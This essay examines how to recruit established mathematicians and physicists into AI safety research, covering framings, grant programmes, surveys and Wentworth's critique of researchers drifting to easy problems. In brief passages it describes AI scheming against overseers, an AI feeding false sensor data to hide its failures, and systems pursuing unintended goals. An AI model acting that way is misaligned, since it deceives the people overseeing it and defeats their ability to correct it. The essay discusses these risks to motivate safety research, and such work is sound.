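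Xiaoyu He argues that it makes sense for many people to work on AI safety because it is a collection of different problems, unlike the Riemann hypothesis. Deciding which preferences an AI system should have is largely moral philosophy, and getting training to instil those preferences reliably is a technical problem. Keeping a superintelligence obedient is a different research programme from building one that would treat people well even if it stopped obeying. If governments agreed to a pause, someone would have to work out how to check that nobody was secretly training a new model. He compares this range of work to the Second World War, when mathematicians contributed to codebreaking, ballistics and operations research as well as to the atomic bomb.

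Another doubt is whether a mid-career mathematician can compete with ambitious young people who grew up with machine learning. Xiaoyu He thinks that mathematicians have learnt to act only within a narrow formal world, and that those who break this habit can do extremely well, because acting effectively outside that world is easier than algebraic geometry. This may be true, but it is based on the people who succeeded, who are the easiest to notice.

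Xiaoyu He answers mathematicians who expect the field to be nothing but ugly linear algebra with the example of programs that cooperate by way of Löb's theorem, the same result that Levine uses. The essay's advice is to begin with a reading course or a short fellowship, so that a professor can try the subject without giving up her career. By this point the essay is presenting an interesting problem, but to readers already convinced by the stakes.

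### Persuading people not to join

*Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* reports that leading mathematicians, including some who have run research groups for decades, are going to OpenAI without having considered the risk of extinction "for five minutes". The evidence is almost entirely the writer's conversations with other mathematicians, so it can't show how common this is. The post was mainly meant to get the basic arguments to such people before they accept a job there, and recruiting any of them to alignment was "much more of a stretch goal".

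It is easier to convince someone not to take a job than to redirect them into a new field. A mathematician who stays where she is doesn't have to learn machine learning, find a well-posed safety problem or wait for a crowded research team to read her application. Her decision may also influence others, because academics like her have, according to the post, enormous soft power in universities.

Only an argument about consequences gives a mathematician a reason to refuse a job at an AI company. These companies have plenty of interesting problems, along with high salaries and more computing power than any university, so a mathematician who chooses by interest alone has good reason to join one. Presenting AI safety as an interesting problem therefore does little to dissuade her.

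One commenter objected that people find it harder to grasp what they shouldn't do than what they should, and that it is hard to admit a problem is real without some way to engage with it. They recommended offering mathematicians a positive vision. The mathematician had thought it common sense that some problems are hard to fix but easy to make worse, but then noticed that this isn't true in mathematics, where a failed proof doesn't make the problem worse. Mathematicians may therefore not be used to asking whether their work could do harm.

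Knowing the stakes doesn't settle whether to join an AI lab. Tsimerman calls AI safety the most important issue of our time and went to OpenAI because he thought an AI lab was the best place to work on it, according to Nichols (2026), in *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*. One commenter said that working at a lab is more reasonable for someone who thinks the main danger is people misusing AI.

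The mathematician had already tried the direct approach of stating their own view when the subject came up and recommending *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. About 20 people they knew personally came to put the probability of doom above 5 per cent, which suggests that professors may listen to talk of extinction. However, the figure is the mathematician's own count, it leaves out failed conversations, and the news about AI was changing minds at the same time. It is also evidence about belief, the second of the five stages, and the post doesn't report what the 20 did next.

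The mathematician's experience with conversations also isn't evidence about letters. The mathematician thought the conversations might work only because colleagues and students already trusted them, and sometimes had to be forceful to stop people from changing the subject to something more comfortable. Repeating this with ten times as many people, most of them vague acquaintances, looked laborious, risky and less effective. The mathematician also found that recommending a book did little without a long preamble or unusual social leverage, and that short online articles did better. A good introduction had to explain the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would seek many of the same things, such as resources. Someone who had written a rival introduction proposed sending different introductions to people at random, an experiment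 that would be easy to run and would provide better evidence than anecdotes.

### The physicists and the bomb

The favourite example among supporters of this approach is the physicists who worked towards an atomic bomb before any government asked them to. Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, more than five years before anyone discovered that uranium atoms could split. He patented the idea and in 1936 assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

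When news of fission reached New York in early 1939, Szilard wanted Enrico Fermi to keep quiet about the possibility of a chain reaction. By Szilard's later account, Fermi's first response was "Nuts!" When their colleague Isidor Rabi asked why, Fermi said the possibility was remote, perhaps 10 per cent. Rabi answered that 10 per cent is not remote if it means we may die of it. Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing the possibility down, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions. Gowers's argument has the same form as Rabi's, though with a much smaller probability.

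Szilard borrowed $2,000 to rent radium for an experiment on whether fission releases the neutrons that a chain reaction needs. That summer he and Eugene Wigner drove to Long Island to see Albert Einstein, who signed a letter of warning to President Roosevelt. The government's first contribution was about $6,000. The Manhattan Project didn't begin until 1942, so for three years these physicists acted because of what was at stake, with very little government support.

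The stakes also affected what they published. In 1940 Szilard pressed Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons and so could be used in a reactor. A scientist who cared only about the physics, or about the credit, would have published it. German physicists later made their own measurement, wrongly concluded that graphite was unsuitable, and relied on heavy water, which was very scarce. Other things held the German project back too.

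Defenders of the interesting-problem framing reply that nuclear physics already had an established theory. By 1939 physicists knew which quantities to measure, such as how many neutrons each fission releases, and broadly knew what the results would mean for building a bomb. The work Szilard and the others did on their own initiative was mostly politics, engineering and experiments within that theory, and nobody founded a new branch of physics because of the war. If alignment needs new basic theory, as MIRI believed, the precedent is little help in working out how to get it. It is more relevant to the parts of safety research where people already know what to try, and those parts have grown.

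The physicists' situation was also unusual because they knew what was at stake without being told. Szilard and Wigner were Hungarian Jews who had left Germany because of the Nazis, and Fermi had left Italy because its racial laws threatened his wife. A professor who reads about AI risk today is weighing a forecast that many of her colleagues think is wrong.

The end of the Manhattan Project is some evidence on whether people who know the stakes of their work notice when it stops helping. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined because he feared that Germany would get the bomb first. In late 1944 he learnt that the Germans had given up on building one, and he left Los Alamos. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalled asking colleagues why they stayed. The most frequent reason was scientific curiosity, since they wanted to find out whether their calculations were right. Curiosity kept them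 at work after the original justification had gone, as advocates of the important-problem framing would predict. But many of those colleagues had joined for the same reason as Rotblat, and almost none of them left. They could notice that the work had lost its original purpose because they knew what that purpose was, but they seldom acted on it.

Fear that someone else would build the atomic bomb led some physicists to help build it. A commenter on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* cited Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, as a modern example of someone whose alarm about AI made him eager to act, with bad results. If a recruiter tells an ambitious scientist that AI could decide the fate of humanity, she may conclude that she should help build it. Recruiters who emphasize the stakes therefore need to explain which kinds of work would make the danger worse.

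### Does alarm cost credibility?

Talk of extinction has put many professors off. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares their suspicion to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Marius Hobbhahn, who discussed AI safety with more than 100 academics, advises against sounding alarmist.

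Much of this suspicion seems to be about the community giving the warning. Transformer, whose main funder is also a large donor to AI safety, describes a field in which researchers often share funders, offices and homes, and publish on LessWrong instead of going through outside review. Krueger has written that some confident claims on LessWrong lead established researchers to conclude that its users know very little. Academics might resist the warning less if it came from a respected colleague with a published record.

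Some of the criticism does count against being motivated by the stakes. Transformer cites a group of researchers who worry that studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against its overseers, could repeat the mistakes of the scientists who tried to teach language to apes some fifty years ago. People who are sincerely worried about rogue AI may be too ready to see it in ambiguous results, and their friends are unlikely to correct them. So caring about the stakes may help a researcher choose a better question but make them a worse judge of the answer. The obvious remedy is to recruit some people who don't share the worry, and presenting the problem as an interesting one is a good way to reach them.

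AI companies issue warnings about AI too, so a professor might well take the whole subject for advertising. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, finds it paradoxical that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed such a warning while pursuing the technology so aggressively.

In September 2026, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president about existential risk from AI. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, responds to the suspicion of hype by arguing that mathematicians can see, independently of AI companies, that the speed of development is very worrying. Terence Tao published Green's post on his blog and supported the letter, but was not eligible to sign because he had worked with the AI industry.

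Now that 42 Fellows have signed the letter, a mathematician risks less embarrassment by raising the subject than she would have a decade ago. But signing did not commit anyone to safety research. The letter also came from mathematics, where AI had just solved some of the field's most famous problems, so professors in other fields may still dismiss the subject.

### Researchers with other worries

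Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), object to tying AI safety so closely to existential risk. They argue that this can exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and lead people who reject predictions of existential catastrophe to oppose safety measures in general. Their review of the literature, most of it peer-reviewed, found a great deal of work on practical problems with existing systems, including making models robust against deliberate attack. Researchers can work on such problems without having an opinion about extinction.

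An essay in Noema warns that attention to rogue superintelligence could distract researchers and regulators from mass surveillance, disinformation and military misuse. It suggests that work on these present problems could unite more people and would also help counter the longer-term risks.

Some mathematicians who are deeply alarmed about AI are worried about something other than extinction. In *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, Gamburd (2026) fears that mathematicians will start to accept theorems that a computer has certified but no human can understand. They would then hold these theorems on authority, much as medieval Christians held articles of faith. A letter about human extinction would not address this concern, but one about keeping AI's reasoning understandable to people might, and it could lead him to some of the same research.

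That suggests a reply to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh. The important-problem framing only requires the recruiter to begin with something that matters, such as surveillance, military accidents or the loss of human understanding. But Gowers's figure of eight million lives comes from the risk of extinction, and smaller harms give a professor less reason to change topic. If the recruiter picks a harm the professor already cares about, she may also agree warmly and carry on with her existing research.

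## The case that fit, careers and money matter more than the framing

A professor who agrees that AI safety matters but continues her existing research may have no practical way to start working on it. In the early 2020s, a physics PhD student asked on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, how to interest more senior researchers in AI safety, and suggested combining the two framings. Someone replied that academics choose work that is doable, important, interesting, publishable and fundable, and that importance and interest seemed the least scarce of the five. If so, the letters to the complexity theorist, one offering interest and the other importance, both offer her something she already has.

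### What researchers already believed

Surveys suggest that many machine learning researchers already thought AI safety was important. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, reports an autumn 2019 survey of 524 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Sixty-eight per cent thought AI safety should have a higher priority, up from 49 per cent in a similar 2016 survey, though the two surveys defined AI safety differently, which may explain some of the rise. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports that about 70 per cent of a much larger group surveyed in late 2023 wanted more priority for safety.

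These figures limit what a persuasive letter could add. If 68 per cent of researchers already agree, a letter that won over all the others would increase the number in agreement by less than half (32 ÷ 68 ≈ 0.47). Only 15 per cent of the 2019 respondents called themselves very familiar with AI safety, the option for people who had worked on it. So at least 53 per cent wanted more safety research but didn't describe themselves as having worked on it.

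However, researchers who say in a survey that a field deserves more attention aren't committing to work on it, and may mean that somebody else should. Zhang and colleagues also defined safety broadly, as making AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, so someone who worried only about self-driving cars could agree. When the survey asked specifically about "value alignment", the researchers surveyed rated it less important than the American public did.

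The sample is also not ideal for a question about professors. Only 17 per cent of those contacted replied, and they had weaker citation records on average than those who didn't. The survey didn't cover mathematicians or physicists, or ask whether researchers found safety interesting, so the forum comment's claim about interest rests on the commenter's own impression. However, the mathematicians who thought many alignment problems were ill-defined or too hard were mostly complaining about doability, which fits the comment well.

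### Why a willing professor might not start

The forum commenter traced all three scarcer qualities to the difficulty of telling good safety work from bad. In most of machine learning, a researcher can show that a method beats the previous best score on a benchmark, a standard test that everyone uses. The commenter thought that AI safety had no benchmark that people really believed in, and perhaps could not have one yet, so someone with the right expertise had to think hard about each paper.

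This makes the work less doable, because a newcomer can't easily tell whether she is making progress. It also makes the work less publishable and less fundable, because neither a referee from outside the field nor a grant panel can easily check its value. A professor could solve the problem for herself by becoming an expert, but that might take a year or two of study without papers. The commenter didn't expect working academics to do that, and thought the most anyone could do quickly was sponsor events to help them judge safety research a little better.

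Researchers have since built many safety benchmarks, but the difficulty remains. In 2025 the foundation Open Philanthropy was still looking for people to create standard tests for interpretability, so that researchers could compare methods.

It is less clear that safety papers lack suitable venues. The PhD student who asked the original question believed that technical safety work could be published at the big machine learning conferences without difficulty, and that is probably true of work on making image classifiers harder to fool. A proof theorist who solved MAIS-01 could send the proof to a logic journal, where reviewers would judge it as logic. Papers that fall between the two fields are harder to publish. For example, a paper that argues for a new way to formalise a safety problem but proves little about it may have too few theorems for a mathematics journal and too few experiments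 for a machine learning conference.

Even a professor who can risk an unusual project may hesitate to give it to a student. A tenured complexity theorist keeps her job if two years of work on debate protocols come to nothing. But her doctoral student has to apply for jobs after four or five years, probably to departments with no safety researchers, and needs papers that those departments will recognise. Professors do much of their research with students, so their students' job prospects limit which projects they can take on.

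Money only partly solves the problem. The Long-Term Future Fund supports many individual researchers, and in a discussion of its grants, one person asked why it based its offers on industry salaries instead of academic ones. The reply was that much of a professor's compensation is prestige and tenure, while the fund can offer only money. Some people conclude that a permanent post would attract more mathematicians than a high salary, and they point to France, which remains strong in mathematics although it pays its researchers modestly. Studies of scientists in other fields have also measured a penalty for changing topic, which a grant may or may not offset.

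Researchers may also need to see how their field connects to AI safety. When Irving invited Lean users to the UK AI Security Institute's alignment conference, he mentioned that the organisers also wanted complexity theorists. The first response was "Curious. Why complexity theory?" Irving answered with a link to the institute's research agenda. Neither a warning nor an isolated puzzle would have explained the connection the person was asking about. Researchers interviewed about AI safety have likewise asked for projects close to their own.

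### How the programmes invited people

Since 2023 several organisations have tried to remove these obstacles with grants, workshops and research visits. They still had to persuade academics to take part, and most of their invitations combined an appeal to the stakes with a promise that the work was manageable.

In December 2023 OpenAI offered $10 million in grants, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* said that superintelligence could arrive within ten years, and called the problem of steering it "one of the most important unsolved technical problems in the world". It then said that there were many tractable problems and "lots of low-hanging fruit". Academic laboratories, non-profits and individuals could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million, and graduate students for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half of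 it for computing and research costs. Applicants needed no experience of alignment and would have an answer within four weeks of the deadline. In return, OpenAI asked for a short email every quarter and public results at the end.

The UK institute's Alignment Project did more to help newcomers find a project. In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, UK AISI wrote that alignment would need people from many fields "who may have never considered this topic before". It offered most projects between £50,000 and £1 million, plus computing. Shortlisted teams spent four weeks improving their proposals with a "research sponsor", an expert who could explain what the field needed. The institute also chose topics it thought existing safety researchers underrated, so outsiders were less likely to find many people already working on them.

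Open Philanthropy's 2025 *Request for Proposals*, which covers 21 research areas and has a budget of about $40 million, suggests different starting points for different readers. It advises AI researchers who already have defined interests to start with the technical list of areas and find their own. Readers who are new to safety or open to several topics are advised to start with the section on motivation, which explains the stakes by describing how AI systems might come to pursue goals that nobody gave them. Open Philanthropy doesn't report having tested this arrangement, but it is a sensible guess about who needs which framing.

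The first step was a 300-word expression of interest, which Open Philanthropy encouraged people to send even if they weren't sure they would accept a grant. It also offered start-up money for new academic labs. Such funding helps researchers while they are still choosing their group's direction, when they have less to abandon than they would ten years later.

The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute at the University of Sydney ran *Mathematical Science of AI Safety*, a six-week programme of talks and discussions, in November and December 2025. The organisers, Daniel Murfet, Susan Wei and Geordie Williamson, thought that many mathematicians wanted to contribute but lacked "a clear entry point into the subject". Their main aim was to work out guiding questions with people at the forefront of AI. They mentioned the risks of adopting AI quickly, but emphasised how little anyone understands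 about what neural networks do and how they learn.

The speakers included Chris Olah of Anthropic, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and Edmund Lau of the UK institute, who answered questions about the research landscape. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, gave technical lectures over several weeks, starting with algorithms that predict sequences efficiently. She didn't give the full argument for why alignment needs this kind of rigour until a talk on the last day, with an abstract that described unaligned superintelligence as the greatest danger facing civilisation. Iliad, a series of conferences on the mathematics of alignment that began in Berkeley in 2024, serves a similar audience.

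FAR.AI, a research non-profit, states the stakes from the start. Its *London Alignment Workshop* aimed to deepen understanding of the risks from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. FAR.AI also makes its workshops fairly easy to attend for the machine learning researchers it wants to reach. It held *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* just before NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, which brought many of them to the city anyway.

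### Who came

UK AISI's programme received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in thirteen applications. The awards totalled £27 million, an average of about £450,000. The more than 700 unfunded proposals are the strongest evidence that money was in short supply. If researchers had not cared about alignment, or had found it dull, the institute would have struggled to fill its programme.

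An application is still a modest commitment. The main statements at the first stage totalled at most 1,200 words, and academics routinely apply for more grants than they expect to win. Some proposals may have been existing projects with a new introduction. UK AISI tried to prevent this by judging whether each proposal was relevant to alignment and by having sponsors work on the shortlisted ones, but outsiders can't tell how often it succeeded.

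The programme reached established academics. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes a project in which Benjamin Van Roy plans to develop a general mathematical model of how training could produce a dangerously misaligned system. John Duchi, a statistician and electrical engineer, leads another project, with Van Roy and Ramesh Johari, on the data an AI agent would need to reflect people's honest preferences.

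UK AISI's announcement gives no figure for how many of the 60 were new to alignment. One award went to LawZero, the non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded to build safer AI. Surya Ganguli, one of the Stanford physicists whose project the institute highlighted, was also among the recipients in Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022), a list of $16.6 million in grants that Open Philanthropy had recommended four years earlier. An eminent grantee from outside computer science is therefore not necessarily new to alignment. The institute announced the awards only in February 2026, so it is also too early to judge the research.

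Less information is available about the other grant programmes. OpenAI and Open Philanthropy do not appear to have published how many people applied, how many won grants or how many of the winners were new to safety. This is especially unfortunate in Open Philanthropy's case, because it described its call as partly an experiment to measure demand for funding.

Some testimony comes from inside the organisation, now called Coefficient Giving. *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (Jake Mendel, 2025) describes the work of finding and improving proposals. A colleague credited Mendel with backing dozens of projects, and thought that many of the able people behind them would have stayed out of AI safety without his grants. If that is accurate, grants have brought in far more people than anyone has been able to name who came for the puzzles. But the colleague was encouraging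 readers to apply for jobs as grantmakers, didn't say how many people would have stayed out, and didn't separate professors from younger researchers.

Attending a workshop is even further from doing research. FAR.AI drew more than 300 researchers to San Diego and, according to *London Alignment Workshop 2026*, more than 200 people to London, including some policymakers and industry experts. These totals don't distinguish newcomers from people who already work on safety. In *My First AI Safety Workshop* (2026), a self-described newcomer who had already joined the field through a fellowship in Cambridge found the bar for attending higher than expected. The Sydney institute's record of its six weeks lists the talks but not attendance, costs or any projects that followed. Many of the speakers were already safety researchers, and potential recruits were more likely to be in the audience.

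### Too few people to judge the proposals

Money became much easier to find while these programmes were running. According to Mendel, his team made $40 million in grants in 2024 and expected to make more than $140 million in 2025, with only three people investigating proposals. In a late 2025 job notice, Coefficient Giving wrote that it had to "aggressively triage" promising proposals because it had too few grantmakers, and that more staff might let it reopen its call, perhaps permanently. By 2026 it was allocating about $1 billion across AI safety and biological risks, and still described itself as acutely short of people.

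FAR.AI has the same problem with a $12 million fund for academics and independent researchers. According to its page on *Grantmaking*, it can consider only people nominated by experts with a strong track record, because it lacks the capacity to evaluate others. This shuts out the people field-builders say they want, because a complexity theorist who has never worked on safety, for example, is unlikely to know anyone who could nominate her.

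The forum commenter seems to have been right about the underlying cause. Extra money doesn't help much if nobody can tell which proposals deserve it, and the people who can tell are mostly busy with their own research. Mendel reports that most people who could succeed as researchers don't want to leave research to give out grants. Open Philanthropy also acknowledged that its 21 areas were biased towards topics its evaluators already knew. A professor whose skills fit one of those topics had a better chance of getting a grant than one whose skills might have mattered more in another area.

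Good grantmakers can help researchers plan more ambitious projects as well as choose which ones to fund. Jason Gross, a researcher in software verification, asked Mendel for $10,000 to pay for computing. After several conversations, Mendel gave him and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million for a much more ambitious project, and they later founded a company. They told Mendel that they would have been very unlikely to attempt something so ambitious without the grant. Gross already had an experiment under way when he approached the funder, so his case is an example of money and advice enlarging a project, which is easier than persuading someone to begin one.

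### Funding that lasts

A professor who moves her group into a new field needs funding for about as long as a doctorate takes. Recent programmes haven't offered much assurance of that. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* cites a report in *The New Yorker* that OpenAI had dissolved its superalignment team, the group behind the Fast Grants. The new fellowship lasts less than five months, from September 2026 to February 2027, and expects each fellow to finish a substantial paper, benchmark or dataset. This might suit someone between jobs, or a professor on leave who wants to try the subject, but a professor couldn't hire a doctoral student with funding that short.

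In February 2026 UK AISI told researchers that applications for a second round of the Alignment Project would open that summer. By August the institute said on its website, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to run other academic grants. Anyone who had spent the spring preparing a proposal would probably have no second round to submit it to that year. In established fields, a rejected applicant can usually try again the next year.

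### Where the money comes from

People who emphasise the stakes can fairly reply that a problem becomes fundable when a government, company or philanthropist decides it is important, and easier to publish when enough editors and referees agree. The Alignment Project exists because its backers accepted that future AI systems might operate in ways people can't understand or control. Coefficient Giving pays for safety research because it wants to prevent catastrophes. Somebody had to convince these funders that the problem was important before they could offer a professor anything.

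This suggests that the important-problem framing may be most effective with people who control budgets, even if the professor herself responds mostly to the funding. It doesn't show that a recruiter should lead with the stakes when writing to her, but a field-builder who dropped the argument about stakes altogether and relied on grants might eventually have none to offer.

The records also can't separate the effect of money from that of framing, because the grant programmes offered both at once. A large fund, a research agenda arranged by discipline and a serious statement of the stakes together attracted eight hundred applications, but a call with the same money and a purely technical description might have attracted just as many, or more. Funders could test this by sending two versions of an announcement to departments chosen at random and comparing the proposals.

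### Paying Terence Tao

For years, people worried about AI have proposed offering millions to Terence Tao, the Fields medallist at UCLA, or to others of his ability. Colbourn (2023), *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money*, gives the most detailed version of the idea. A panel of leading alignment researchers would choose a dream team, and each member would receive perhaps $5 million to work on alignment for a year. Colbourn was open to much larger sums and to periods as short as three months. Recruits would start with a two-week retreat, and those who became engaged with the problem would take a sabbatical from their universities, which might receive an endowment for releasing them.

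Eliezer Yudkowsky responded that MIRI would "absolutely pay him" if Tao turned up wanting to work on alignment. But whenever Yudkowsky had asked about making an offer, his advisers told him that money doesn't get people at Tao's level to work on problems that don't interest them. He added that "we" had already verified extensively that offering money doesn't work particularly well for university professors. He didn't describe the offers or the responses, so it is hard to know how much weight to give this claim.

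There are examples on both sides. Abhinav Kumar, who helped to solve a famous problem about packing spheres in 24 dimensions, left a post at MIT for the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies. Huawei has recruited four Fields medallists, but Colbourn concedes that they have continued to work on subjects close to their earlier research, as Yudkowsky's advisers would predict. It isn't clear how much the money mattered in either case. Few people who say that money doesn't motivate them have had to turn down an offer of around $5 million. Colbourn also argues that a mathematician who has no use for a larger house might still want that much to endow scholarships or found an institute.

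Yudkowsky also objected that the plan would fail even if the money attracted famous mathematicians, because they have made their names in fields where it is quickly clear whether a result is right. In alignment, he argued, they wouldn't know where the real difficulties are or be able to tell good work from bad, and neither would the people paying them $5 million each. Colbourn replied that the question had become urgent enough to settle by experiment, and he offered to contribute a significant share of his own wealth.

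The experiment didn't take place, at least in that form. Before publishing the proposal, Colbourn privately asked people and organisations who might have run it, but none would. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders had been expected to give heavily to such causes, collapsed in November 2022, and he thought it inappropriate to propose lavish spending straight afterwards. By the time he published, he considered a worldwide moratorium on advanced AI more urgent. This history concerns whether funders were willing to make an offer, and is no evidence of how Tao would have answered one.

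In 2022, a LessWrong user who signs as P. posted a draft email asking Tao to work on alignment and invited objections. The draft argued from importance. It conceded that alignment wasn't the most interesting problem to Tao, but insisted that it was extremely important and urgent, and warned that it would affect his family. Readers who shared P.'s worry mostly disliked the letter. One found it pushy, because Tao had no reason to trust a stranger's view of what was urgent, and recommended sending technical arguments instead of introductory material. Others thought that the approach should come from someone Tao respected, and that a series of clumsy emails could use up his patience.

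P. then learned that someone with a much better chance of success was about to contact Tao, and turned to other candidates. The outcome isn't in the thread. Tao's support for the Royal Society Fellows' letter in 2026 shows that he has since come to take the risk seriously, but not that anyone recruited him. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson did work on alignment at OpenAI for a time, after readers of his blog asked him directly what would persuade him to work on it and the company made him an offer.

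Another reply to P. questioned whether Tao was the right person to pursue. The writer, who was using random matrices to study AI systems, noted that Tao had written a book on random matrix theory, so a problem in that area might appeal to him. But it would probably be better to look for less famous mathematicians whose specialty is relevant to a particular safety problem, since they would be easier to reach and might have more to contribute. At the Alignment Project's average award, $5 million would fund about eight projects by such mathematicians.

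## The case that recruits drift to the wrong problems

Suppose the complexity theorist wins a grant, learns the field from a good mentor and publishes three papers on debate between AI systems. Some alignment researchers would still expect her work not to make AI any safer. They think the number of recruits matters less than who the recruits are and what they are working on a few years later, because able people often settle on easy problems.

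John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) makes this complaint about the field as a whole. Streetlighting is named after a joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. Wentworth mostly explains why researchers streetlight. He assumes that most safety research fits the joke, so his essay offers less to readers who doubt it, and he refers them to other essays, including Nate Soares's *How Various Plans Miss the Hard Bits of the Alignment Challenge*. Soares fears that an AI system's abilities will at some point spread quickly to new areas while its alignment fails to keep up, which would break safety properties that had held until then. Research on how today's models behave might then be little help.

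### Alice, Bob and Carol

Wentworth imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob, who have just finished computer science degrees and joined a training programme or won a short grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of making an AI system report what it knows even when nobody can check its answer. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, gets some small but tangible results, and feels that he is making progress, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him.

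Funders can easily see that Bob has produced something, but they can hardly measure whether his work affects humanity's survival. Over many Alices and Bobs, researchers stay on the easy problems and leave the hard ones, without anyone behaving badly. Wentworth acknowledges that this would happen even if the easy problems were the right ones, so the story can't show that Bob chose badly.

Bob's topic is also the one both letters offered the complexity theorist. Wentworth thinks Bob has made no progress on anything likely to be a bottleneck. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* called this view massively overconfident, because the known objections concern the worst case in theory, and a patchwork of imperfect methods might still work in practice.

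Selection can also operate through AI companies. Wentworth describes a company head who wants to win the race to build advanced AI but also needs a safety strategy. One expert tells him that safety is incompatible with racing. Another has a theory that, loosely interpreted, allows it. He adopts the second expert's theory, and a distorted version of it becomes company policy. A professor whose money or collaborators come from such a company would then find much more support for one kind of problem than another.

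Carol, the third researcher, drifts on her own. She starts on the same problem as Alice and notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. If a system guarding a vault can feed a false picture to the camera, people won't know when it has failed, so they can't learn from its failures or train it on the right answers. Carol wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors at all. Within seconds she sees that she has nowhere to start, so she turns back to something easier.

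The recruit justifies working on an easier problem only after she has chosen it. She might add a simplifying assumption and say that the problem is impossible without it, or say that her work will help with near-term systems, which can then solve the rest. Wentworth thinks that most often she just doesn't ask whether the easier problem is useful, because her colleagues treat it as if it is. If someone argues her out of one justification, she will find another.

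As evidence, Wentworth cites a workshop where people tried to solve levels of the puzzle video game *Baba Is You* on the first attempt. Apparently they very reliably introduced assumptions of this kind. When a commenter asked whether researchers really flinch like Carol, someone answered that five years earlier researchers had openly said that the real problems were too difficult and that they needed to eat and have friends. Another commenter, who had met 100 to 200 people in AI safety over about two years, thought the vast majority were doing tractable, comfortable work. These reports are about what people work on, though, and an outsider can't tell from that whether a researcher flinched or made a sensible choice.

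Carol knows what the work is for, but she turns away because she has no idea how to begin, and reminding her of the stakes again wouldn't show her how. Her story is awkward for advocates of the important-problem framing, who expect a recruit to choose better problems if she knows what the work is for.

### Recruiting at the level of a physics postdoc

Wentworth mostly blames recruitment. In his account, the main way into alignment for several years had been university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The clubs attracted fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates, who didn't know enough to see how to start on the hard problems. He had tried to train such people himself and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study.

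Wentworth would instead recruit people with roughly the ability and knowledge of a physics postdoc. They don't need a doctorate, and he has only an undergraduate degree himself. In his experience, physicists who understand the hard parts of alignment tend to see ways to start on them immediately. In the comments, he attributed this mainly to how much applied mathematics they know, and less to raw intelligence. People usually get started on a hard problem by noticing that it resembles a familiar one and using the tools that worked there.

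A physics professor has even more of those tools, so this argument supports recruiting some established academics, but it also counts against the problems most likely to attract them. Levine's survey offers mathematicians well-posed questions, and funders like proposals with a clear output. By Wentworth's reasoning, such problems could turn a first-rate physicist into a more productive Bob. A recruiter who agreed with him would describe the hard part to the physicist, explain why the known approaches fail, and ask whether she saw another way to approach it. That recruiter might not write to the complexity theorist at all, because Wentworth doubts that a doctorate in almost any other technical field gives the same general skill as one in physics.

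Others doubted that technical skill was the scarce quality. One commenter thought the work required an unusual willingness to stay confused, and noted that Darwin and Einstein went years without publishable results on their main questions. A sceptic replied that they had not yet seen promising work from anyone who had this temperament but wasn't also visibly very clever. Another pointed out that if good work shows no results for years, funders will struggle to decide whom to support.

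Wentworth also wants the physicists to form a community mostly separate from the current field, so that their colleagues reward progress on hard problems. He gives the Iliad conference as an early example. In response, Vanessa Kosoy pointed to MIRI, which had been such a community. She credits it with founding the field and making solid contributions, but thinks it became something of an echo chamber and, out of hubris, engaged too little with earlier research. MIRI is only one case, but it suggests that isolation can cut researchers off from useful criticism as well as from bad incentives.

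A physics PhD student, close to the kind of recruit Wentworth wants, replied to his post. The student believed AI was going to kill everyone and wanted to help, but had no research ideas. Their only lead was MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, and they feared it would result in streetlighting.

The student received contradictory advice. One person recommended starting from scratch with other physicists and looking at the existing field only as an anthropologist would study aliens. Another thought that even a useless MATS project would teach the student about other research directions, and that the student could drop it afterwards. TsviBT, a researcher who has worked on the theory of minds and agents, replied that the project would use up energy and hope and surround the student with people who expected more work of the same kind. A defender of MATS disagreed, but conceded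 that new researchers should get a year or two of support without six-month grant deadlines.

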